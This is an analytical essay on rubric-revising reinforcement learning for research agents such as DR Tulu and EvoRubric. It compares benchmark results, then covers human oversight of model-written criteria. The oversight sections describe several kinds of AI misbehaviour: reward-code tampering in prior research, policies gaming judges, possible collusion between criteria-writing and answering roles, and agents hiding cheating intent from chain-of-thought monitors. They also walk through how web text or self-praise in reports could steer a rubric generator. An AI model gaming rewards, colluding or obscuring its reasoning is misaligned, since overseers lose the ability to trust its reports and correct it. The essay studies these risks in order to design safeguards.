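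OpenAI Deep Research scored higher on three of the four benchmarks, so DR Tulu's lead comes entirely from SQAv2, mainly from its citation scores there. The two systems covered the expected content about equally well (92.4 for DR Tulu and 91.5 for OpenAI's system), but DR Tulu scored 71.6 for citation recall and OpenAI's system 43.1. DR Tulu cites the exact snippet it used, while OpenAI's system gives only a web address, so the evaluation had to download the page and look for support there. Snippets help readers check claims, but they don't improve the report's content.

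The OpenAI scores have other weaknesses. The DeepResearchBench score comes from the benchmark's own leaderboard, and the HealthBench and ResearchQA scores come from only 100 questions each because the system was expensive to run. DR Tulu answered 1,000 HealthBench questions and 776 ResearchQA questions. In a test with GPT-4.1 as the agent, two attempts at the same HealthBench question differed by 17.1 points on average. With 100 questions, that variation would typically change the overall score by about two points between runs.

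OpenAI's published SQAv2 score of 79.6 may also be a misprint. Its four parts average 76.9, and the same calculation gives the published total for the other systems. With 76.9, DR Tulu's overall lead would be about 1.4 points instead of 0.7.

The difference in cost is much clearer. Shao and colleagues estimate that an SQAv2 question cost $0.0019 with DR Tulu, $0.29 with GPT-5 and search, and $1.80 with OpenAI Deep Research. Coming close to such systems with an eight-billion-parameter model is a substantial result, whichever has the slightly higher average. But the comparison doesn't show what revision contributed, because the systems differ in almost every other respect too.

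### A test on rare genetic diseases

The same limitation applies to GeneticDiseasesQA, a set of 47 questions about 24 disease-causing gene variants that Shao and colleagues built from data curated by medical experts. Some gene therapies suit only variants that work in a particular way, so a typical question asks whether a variant disables a protein or gives it a harmful new activity. The answer has to combine evidence from databases, research papers and case reports. DR Tulu had no special training for this task.

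GPT-4.1 graded each report on whether it contained the experts' key facts, whether the cited sources supported its claims, whether it used the kind of evidence requested, and whether it related sources to one another. DR Tulu did better than untrained Qwen3-8B on all four. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both with search, included more of the experts' facts, but DR Tulu was competitive with them on the other three measures.

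In one published example, DR Tulu writes that a variant linked to a form of migraine most likely makes a calcium channel overactive, then adds that it found no direct laboratory measurements of that variant. Disclosing such a gap is useful in a medical report. However, the grading of support was lenient when only a source's title was available, because the checker was instructed to count the source as supporting the claim if the title looked relevant.

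Shao and colleagues prevented their own search tools from retrieving the paper that contained the answers. They could not do the same for the commercial systems, although none of those systems cited the paper. The test shows that the finished agent can handle an unfamiliar specialist task, but it didn't include a version trained with fixed rubrics, or even the version before reinforcement learning.

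### EvoRubric's comparison without search

Guan and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled comparison on tasks without search. They trained separate policies for medicine, writing and science, with 3,000 questions each, and repeated every run with three random seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which played no part in the training, judged the answers on five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
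|---|---|---|
| None | 48.30 | 54.53 |
| Fixed rubrics | 52.90 | 59.05 |
| Rubrics revised by an untrained generator | 53.19 | 59.07 |
| Rubrics revised by a trained generator | 56.28 | 61.13 |

Revision by an untrained generator of the same size added 0.29 points for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger one. Based on the variation between seeds, the first difference has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so both results are consistent with no effect. On LLMEval-Med, the untrained generator did 1.2 points worse than the fixed rubric at 8B.

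The trained generator beat fixed rubrics by 3.4 points at 8B and 2.1 points at 14B, with a higher score on every benchmark. The largest gain was 6.2 points on HealthBench, which was also the source of the medical training data. On LLMEval-Med, which supplied none of that data, the gain was only 0.8 points. The revised criteria may have mostly trained the policy to write answers that score well on HealthBench. Part of the gain may also come from extra training, since the same model learned to write both criteria and answers.

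A stronger generator raised the HealthBench score even without being trained to write rubrics. When GPT-4.1 wrote the new criteria for the 8B medical policy, the policy scored 42.3, compared with 39.5 with the untrained Qwen generator and 38.9 with fixed rubrics. On LLMEval-Med, GPT-4.1's criteria did no better than fixed rubrics. The trained generator outperformed GPT-4.1 by 2.9 points on HealthBench and 0.8 on LLMEval-Med. Human annotators compared answers to 50 medical questions and preferred the trained generator's policy in 48% of cases and GPT-4.1's in 38%. On factual correctness, they slightly favored GPT-4.1's policy, by 44% to 42%.

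Revision also added less when the first rubric was better. With fixed rubrics written by experts, the 8B model scored 41.8 on HealthBench, and revision by the trained generator raised this by 2.8 points. When the first rubrics were the model's own, revision added 6.2 points, and the final score was about the same as with the expert rubrics.

### Why this doesn't replicate or refute DR Tulu

The untrained Qwen generator in the table had only the answers to compare. RLER's generator is also untrained, but it is GPT-4.1 and reads what eight rollouts found on the web, so the near-zero result for Qwen shouldn't be read as a failed replication of DR Tulu. The version with GPT-4.1 removes the difference in generator strength but still leaves out the documents.

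The runs also had very different lengths. Guan and colleagues made four passes through their questions, which takes about 190 steps at their batch size. DR Tulu's comparison ran for 2,500 steps, or about nine passes, and the benefit of revision grew over that time. If revision needs many passes to help, four may have been too few to show much benefit.

The results for the trained generator don't confirm DR Tulu's findings either. They show that learning to write criteria can help on medical, writing and science questions answered without search, but RLER doesn't train its generator. Guan and colleagues note that DR Tulu also includes training in search and citation.

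### Adding criteria to human-written rubrics

OnlineRubrics, the method that compares answers in pairs, started from human-written rubrics, so its baseline was harder to beat. Rezaei and colleagues tested it, without search, on held-out questions whose rubrics contained only human-written criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged these answers, whereas GPT-4.1-mini was the judge during training. They also tried adding criteria that the generator wrote from a single answer the model gave before training. This is close to the missing third run described above, because those criteria stay fixed as the policy changes.

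| Measure | Fixed human rubrics | Plus criteria from the original model's answers | Plus criteria from comparing current answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score, general requests | 61.0 | 62.9 | 63.2 |
| Rubric score, expert questions | 39.2 | 40.9 | 41.5 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 46.4 | 48.1 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 28.0 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 52.4 | 51.1 | 56.5 |
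| GPQA-Diamond | 36.2 | 33.6 | 38.1 |

The version in the last column, which compares the current policy with the policy from the previous step, beat fixed rubrics on every measure in the table. But on the two rubric scores, using criteria from the original model's answers gave most of the same gain, so much of the benefit there seems to come from having more criteria.

Comparing current answers has a clearer advantage on the other four measures. Its largest gain over fixed rubrics, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 after adjusting for answer length, so much of the improvement probably reflects longer answers. The two kinds of added criteria also differ in more than timing. One is written from a pair of answers and the other from a single answer, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage comes from tracking the policy or from making comparisons. The scores have no margins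 of error, and the gain of 1.9 points over fixed rubrics on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about four of its 198 questions.

### Deciding when to revise

RACE instead tests when to update the generator. It beat EvoLM's fixed schedule by an average of 1.7 points on eight benchmarks without search. Chen and colleagues report that RACE beat the strongest fixed schedule on all eight.

Their preliminary fixed-schedule run, the one whose tie rate reached 44%, shows that continued revision doesn't guarantee further improvement. Its average on five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, science and instruction following was 60.8 at step 500 and 61.0 at step 1,000. The policy may have had little left to gain on these tests, since it already scored 95.8 on one of them, GSM8K, at step 500. The experiment had no fixed-rubric run for comparison, so it can't show whether revision was still helping at that point.

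### What other groups found with RLER

Two other groups have compared versions of RLER with fixed rubrics on tasks without search. Tian and colleagues found that RLER did slightly worse on video scripts, and Ong and colleagues found a difference of less than a point on social reasoning. These results are fairly consistent with those for EvoRubric's untrained generator. Without search results to draw on, revision by an untrained generator often adds little, although GPT-4.1's gain on HealthBench is an exception. All three groups were testing RLER against their own methods, so they had less reason to tune it carefully.

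For research agents, the closest comparison by another group is Zhu and colleagues' DeepRubric, which builds its rubrics from evidence trees and never revises them. It reached about the same average as DR Tulu had after 1,900 steps, with far fewer rollouts, so a good fixed rubric can take an agent of this size to a similar level. The two projects also used different questions, example transcripts and judges (DeepRubric used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a five-level scale), so the comparison doesn't show that revision is unnecessary. Revising DeepRubric's criteria might improve its results further.

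DeepRubric would be a good setting for a direct test of revision because its agent trains by searching a local collection that returns the same documents every time. A run takes about 750 GPU-hours, so three runs with revision and three without would take roughly 4,500, plus the compute needed to write new criteria. Each run would visit each question only once. This could test whether criteria written from the current reports help immediately, but testing whether it helps to keep them for later visits would require longer runs.

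## Keeping people in control of criteria a model writes

People used to decide what counts as a good report. When a model revises a rubric, it takes over part of that decision. How much control people keep depends on who writes the criteria and who applies them.

### Four degrees of influence

| Arrangement | Example | What a person can inspect | What a person can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's reports prompt new criteria, which people write | The requirement about directness that Viswanathan and colleagues added by hand | The reports and the criteria | Any criterion, before it takes effect |
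| A separate model writes the criteria | RLER, OnlineRubrics | The reports, the criteria and the generator's prompt | Any criterion, or the generator itself |
| The policy writes the criteria | EvoRubric, EvoLM, RACE | The criteria and a frozen judge's marks | Any criterion, or the policy's role as writer |
| The policy also judges | SCORE | The criteria and the policy's own marks | The list of options the policy chooses from, or the whole run |

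RLER and SCORE train agents that search. The other examples come from tasks without search.

In RLER, the agent affects the rubric only through its searches and reports. The generator, GPT-4.1, stays the same throughout the run, so a developer can test it beforehand and expect similar behavior later. If the policy writes the criteria, every training update can change how it writes them, even when training doesn't reward the criteria. Guan and colleagues note this about their run without a generator reward, in which both roles still shared parameters. If the policy also judges, its marks can't serve as an independent check, so a person has to mark some reports separately to check the scores.

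The last column lists what a person could veto. Neither RLER's nor EvoRubric's published training loop has a step where a person approves criteria, so a developer who wants a veto has to add that step.

Some methods let people control the criteria through a single document or memory. In the *Open Rubric System* (2026), a model compares two responses and writes criteria for them under a fixed meta-rubric, a document of general rules for criteria. People can debate and edit one document far more easily than thousands of criteria, though the model still interprets it. *SibylSense*, by Xu, Potje and colleagues, keeps the rubric generator's weights frozen and adapts the generator through a memory. A developer can undo a bad change by restoring an earlier version of the memory, without retraining the generator.

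### Why let a model write criteria at all

For open-ended tasks, the alternative to written criteria is often a reward model or a judge that returns one number. A person who disagrees with the number can't tell from it what to correct. When a written criterion is wrong, people can find the error, discuss it and fix it.

Guan and colleagues give an example from medical questions answered without search, in which a person with diabetes asks how to store insulin. The starting criteria cover refrigeration, heat, freezing, sunlight and a general 28-day limit for opened insulin. One sampled answer adds that a particular long-acting insulin keeps for 56 days at room temperature, and that users should roll cloudy insulin gently instead of shaking it. Another discusses insulin pens. From these differences, the generator writes four new criteria, covering storage times for each type of insulin, gentle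 rolling, instructions for each device, and checking with the package insert or a pharmacist.

A pharmacist could check the 56-day figure in a minute. The fourth criterion is more debatable, because the method's screening prompt treats "consult a doctor" as trivial advice for most questions. If a reviewer rejects this criterion, the developer can delete it and recompute the scores from the remaining marks.

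The new criteria are also more specific than a busy expert might have thought to write before seeing any answers. Such an expert might not have anticipated faults like the stray Python code in DR Tulu's one-question trial, either. In their announcement of the model, Shao and colleagues list other faults that negative criteria can target, such as padding a report with irrelevant content to seem thorough, or adding citations without real synthesis. They say such criteria quickly suppress emerging exploits, but the published evidence for that is mostly the one-question trial.

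### Shared blind spots and self-preference

Invalid criteria can pass a check by a related model. EvoRubric's human auditors found some in the final store, even though a frozen copy of the starting policy had screened them. In the 14B run, the number of invalid criteria rose from 2 of 167 stored criteria after the first pass to 6 of 139 after the fourth.

These errors may have got through because the writer and the screener came from the same model, but a different model might have accepted the same criteria. Guan and colleagues could test this by having a screener from another model family check the stored criteria and counting how many more of the invalid ones it rejects.

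There is better evidence that models favor their own output when judging than when writing criteria. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tended to rate their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. A generator with the same tendency could write criteria that describe its own style. The risk would be greatest when the policy writes the criteria, but it could also affect DR Tulu, which learned its early habits from GPT-5 and then trained on criteria from another OpenAI model.

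### A shift towards what is easy to check

The evidence for this shift comes from fixed rubrics, on questions answered without search. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training mostly taught their policy to include more of what the rubric listed, while accuracy and conciseness fell.

Revision could make the problem worse, because generators are instructed to prefer criteria that are easy to verify. DR Tulu's prompt specifies "observable, objective, actionable criteria". This instruction is sensible when the judge is weak, but it favors "gives the number of cyclists before and after the law" over "weighs the conflicting studies fairly", even if a reader cares more about the second.

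The evidence on evolving criteria is mixed. The annotators compared EvoRubric's medical answers with those of two other policies and also judged the qualities below.

| Quality | Against the untrained Qwen3-8B generator (win / tie / loss, %) | Against GPT-4.1 as generator (win / tie / loss, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 20 / 52 / 28 | 36 / 18 / 46 |
| Conciseness | 54 / 36 / 10 | 68 / 18 / 14 |
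| Relevance | 58 / 30 / 12 | 62 / 26 / 12 |
| Safety | 16 / 76 / 8 | 16 / 68 / 16 |

EvoRubric's answers were shorter and more relevant but somewhat less complete, the opposite of the pattern with fixed rubrics. This may be partly because its screening model rejects criteria that reward length. So a rubric that a model revises need not push answers towards ever longer lists. But the annotators didn't compare EvoRubric with a fixed rubric or with the original model, so we can't tell from the table whether answers became more concise or less concise over training.

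### Cooperation between the writer and the policy

A model that writes both the answers and the criteria might learn to write criteria that its own answers will meet. This concern is an inference, because no result described here shows deliberate cooperation between the two roles.

EvoRubric's reward gives the generator little incentive to write criteria that favor the policy's answers. The method computes advantages separately for writing criteria and for answering. The generator gets no reward for high-scoring answers, and it loses reward for a criterion that every answer meets. But the two roles share parameters, so the criteria can still come to favor the answers. If the policy learns to end every medical answer with advice to see a pharmacist, the same tendency may lead it to write a criterion that rewards such advice.

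The closest case is the 30-billion-parameter research agent that Mei and colleagues trained on its own rubrics. In the fourth round, its training reward rose while its benchmark scores collapsed. Cooperation could explain this, but rubrics that had become too easy or no longer measured what makes a good report would explain it equally well. A developer could look for cooperation by training two policies separately and scoring each one's reports with the other's criteria. It would be a warning sign if each policy scored much higher under its own criteria than independent readers thought it should.

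*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In one task, the model could edit the checklist that recorded whether it had finished its work. After this training, it edited the code that set its own reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts. DR Tulu's agent has only search tools and can't edit its rubric. But a policy can earn credit it doesn't deserve without such access, by writing answers that the judge misreads, as Mahmoud and colleagues later showed with fixed rubrics.

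### Text that steers the generator

RLER's generator takes web text as input, so a web page could influence what training rewards. Suppose a helmet maker writes on its site that any complete guide must mention the company's safety standard, and two of eight reports mention it. The generator is meant to find details that separate the better reports, so it might write the criterion "mentions the company's safety standard". The two reports would then gain credit in the current update. The criterion's scores would have a standard deviation of 0.43, so it would also have a good chance of being kept until the question comes up again.

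This is an inference, since Shao and colleagues don't report testing it. Their prompt for writing evolving criteria contains no instruction to ignore requests or sales talk in the retrieved text. A misleading page normally affects one report, but during training it would help change the model's weights. One page on one question out of 9,000 would have little effect, but a site that appears in thousands of searches might have more.

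Reports can also contain such text. An agent that describes its report as exceptionally thorough might lead the generator to put it in the better group and then write criteria to explain why it is better. Wang and colleagues showed, on tasks without search, that policies learn to praise themselves when a judge rewards it. An easy way to test whether self-praise also influences the generator would be to add a sentence of praise to half the reports in a saved group and compare the resulting criteria.

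### How much there is to read

DR Tulu's training data has about 9,000 questions, and the generator can propose up to five criteria for each, so a single pass can produce up to 45,000 criteria. The full run, with 4,000 steps of 32 questions, could produce up to 640,000. The real number is lower because the generator may return fewer than five criteria for a question, or none.

Reading a criterion about style might take a minute, and checking a stated fact against a source might take five. About 52% of DR Tulu's evolving criteria state a fact, so the average would be about three minutes per criterion. At that rate, one pass through the criteria would take about 2,300 hours, more than a year's work for one person. EvoRubric's audit used a majority vote among three people, and doing the same here would triple the total.

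Approving criteria before they take effect is harder still. Each step can produce 160 new criteria, which would take about eight hours to read, and a step in DR Tulu's run took about 25 minutes on average. To avoid slowing the run, about 20 reviewers would have to be working at any given time, day and night, for 70 days. Writing the criteria costs much less. Guan and colleagues paid about $186 per run to generate rubrics with GPT-4.1 in EvoRubric's medical runs, which would pay for about six hours of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour.

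The table compares three ways to review one pass. The figures for recurring types assume 200 types with five examples of each.

| Approach | Criteria read | Time | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 45,000 | 2,300 hours | Any fault a reviewer can recognize | Faults that show only in the reports |
| A random sample | 400 | 21 hours | The overall error rate | Rare but serious faults |
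| Recurring types | 1,000 | 51 hours | Trends, such as more criteria about length | One false fact in an ordinary-looking criterion |

If 5% of the criteria are invalid, a random sample of 400 would estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. But a fault that occurs in one criterion in a thousand would affect 45 criteria in the pass, and the sample would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. It would probably miss an error like the warfarin criterion that Mei and colleagues describe.

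DR Tulu's output format would make it easier to review criteria by type, because the generator gives every evolving criterion a short general title, such as "Edge Case Handling" or "Causal Misattribution". After each pass, a developer could count the titles and read examples of those becoming more common. Doing this and reviewing a random sample would take about 70 hours per pass, which is realistic for a funded project. Criteria on medical or legal questions could get a larger share of the time, because one false fact there may do real harm.

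A better record of sources would also save time. The initial search-based criteria include the identifiers of their supporting snippets, so a reviewer can go straight to the evidence, but the evolving criteria have only a title and a description. Requiring the generator to cite the page behind each factual criterion would probably cut most of the five minutes.

### Whether the generator reads the agent's reasoning

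The GPT-4.1 generator probably read the reasoning that DR Tulu writes between searches, though the paper never says so directly. Shao and colleagues state that the generator receives the sampled responses, "including the search context and final answers", and elsewhere they call this input the full rollouts. They define the text of a rollout as including the agent's reasoning, and they don't mention removing it. When they used Qwen3-8B as the generator, they passed it only the final answers "as opposed to the full output trajectory". Anyone who reuses the public training code can check whether the prompts include the reasoning by logging one that is sent to the generator.

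The question matters because people use a model's written reasoning to find out what it is trying to do. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized a coding agent during training when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The agent learned to hide this intention and kept cheating.

RLER's judge marks only the final report, so any pressure on the agent's reasoning would be indirect. Suppose an agent notes in its reasoning that it will add irrelevant studies to look thorough. The generator reads this and writes a criterion against padding. The judge then penalizes every padded report in the group, including those whose reasoning never mentioned the plan. Over many groups, reasoning that states the plan will appear mostly in penalized rollouts, while unstated padding will sometimes go unpenalized.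 GRPO gives the reasoning the same advantage as the report, so training might teach the agent to stop stating the plan before it learns to stop padding. This is an inference from how the method works, and Shao and colleagues don't report measuring it.

As of September 2026, OpenAI says it hides models' reasoning from automated graders. DR Tulu's judge is consistent with this practice, since its prompt contains only the question, the response and one criterion. The generator, which writes the criteria, is a harder case because it gives no marks but determines what the judge will mark. A developer who adopts this practice should state whether it also covers the generator.

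Withholding an agent's step-by-step reasoning from the verifier would probably do little harm. Shao and colleagues mention this reasoning as one kind of extra information that can help a verifier, but the search results and the report are enough to show, for example, that an agent found a retraction and left it out. Giving the verifier only those two therefore looks like the safer default. A separate monitor could still read the reasoning and alert people, as long as its findings don't feed into the reward.

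### Keeping some criteria under human control

The simplest safeguard is a set of human-written criteria that the generator can't change. OnlineRubrics has one, because it adds new criteria to an existing human rubric. DR Tulu also has persistent criteria, but models wrote them.

How much persistent criteria influence a policy depends on how their scores are combined with those of evolving criteria. DR Tulu adds all its criteria into one sum. If a question has five persistent criteria and ten evolving ones, all positive with equal weight, the persistent ones account for only a third of the possible points. EvoRubric scores the two sets separately, each on a scale from −1 to 1, and then adds the scores, so adding new criteria can't reduce the range of the original set's score.

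Even then, if all eight answers score the same on the persistent criteria, the evolving criteria alone determine the ranking. The persistent criteria still protect against decline, because they affect the ranking again as soon as some answers fail them.

Developers can keep expert criteria for the sake of control and still benefit from revision. In the medical runs by Guan and colleagues, which were done without search, the starting criteria stayed in place throughout. With revision, Qwen3-8B scored 44.6 on HealthBench when experts had written those criteria and 45.1 when the model had. Both scores were higher than without revision. The half-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the model-initialized version, which was 0.7, so keeping the expert criteria lowered performance little, if at all. However, the test used one model size and one benchmark, and the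 paper doesn't include an audit of the criteria that the model added to the expert rubrics.

People's criteria also change. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Parreira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool for setting up automatic evaluation. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. In the later insulin case, a model did much the same thing when it drew new criteria from differences between answers. A person who approves a rubric before training is therefore in a weak position to judge it. A good review would show each new criterion next to the reports that prompted it and let the reviewer revise the persistent criteria between runs.

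### Checks during and after training

A frozen screener can't drift along with the policy, and people can measure its accuracy before relying on it, but that accuracy may not hold for the whole run. EvoRubric rewards its generator for each criterion that passes the screener, so the generator may gradually learn which invalid criteria the screener accepts. This could explain the rising share of invalid criteria, but a simpler explanation is that invalid criteria build up because they stay in the store. People could help distinguish between these explanations by checking some of the screener's latest decisions after each pass.

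When something goes wrong, logs let people reconstruct what happened. For each criterion, a log should record its text, the reports and pages the generator had read, the generator's version and prompt, the marks for every report, and the step at which the software deleted it. Without a log, pruning leaves no record of criteria that may have shaped the policy hundreds of steps earlier. But a log has no effect on training unless someone reads it, and hundreds of thousands of entries again give reviewers too much to read.

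Human evaluation on new questions tests the result directly, whoever wrote the criteria, but it needs enough questions. In EvoRubric's comparison with the untrained generator, annotators preferred EvoRubric's answers on 21 prompts and the other answers on 14, with 15 ties. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance nearly a third of the time. A developer would need about 280 prompts to reliably detect a true 60-to-40 preference with a similar share of ties. That is much less work than reviewing 45,000 criteria, though a long research report takes longer to read than a medical answer.

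Developers can also use these checks to decide when to stop training. Shao and colleagues ended DR Tulu's main run at around 4,000 steps because performance had started to level off, though they note that more training might have helped slightly. A stopping rule based on benchmark scores helps avoid wasting computing time, but it gives less protection against a faulty rubric because the benchmarks may reward the same faults. A developer could decide before the run to pause if more than a set share of sampled criteria are invalid, or if blind readers prefer an earlier checkpoint. Setting these thresholds in advance matters because a team that has spent weeks on a run will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

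### What developers disclose

DR Tulu is unusually open. Shao and colleagues released the model, the data, the training code and the framework for generating rubrics, and the paper prints the generator's prompt. Still, it isn't entirely clear which model wrote the initial criteria. The main text names GPT-4.1 as the rubric generator, but an appendix says that GPT-4.1-mini generated the initial rubrics. If the appendix is right, GPT-4.1-mini both judged the reports and wrote the persistent criteria for about 5,000 of the questions. The other 4,000 or so came with rubrics that OpenAI models had written for an earlier project. Either way, the paper describes no training criteria written by people.

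The paper calls for human oversight of how the finished agent is used, especially in high-stakes settings. But it describes no human review of the criteria during training.

Guan and colleagues at Alibaba disclose more about quality. They publish the prompts for writing and screening criteria, the number of stored criteria that auditors rejected, and how often the screening model disagreed with people. These figures come from only 20 prompts, but an outsider can use them to judge how far to trust the process. OpenAI's system card for deep research mentions rubrics in training but not whether people or models wrote them. Developers could briefly state who wrote the criteria, how many there were, what share people reviewed and how many they rejected. This would reveal no trade secrets, and users would know whether anyone had checked what the agent was trained to do.
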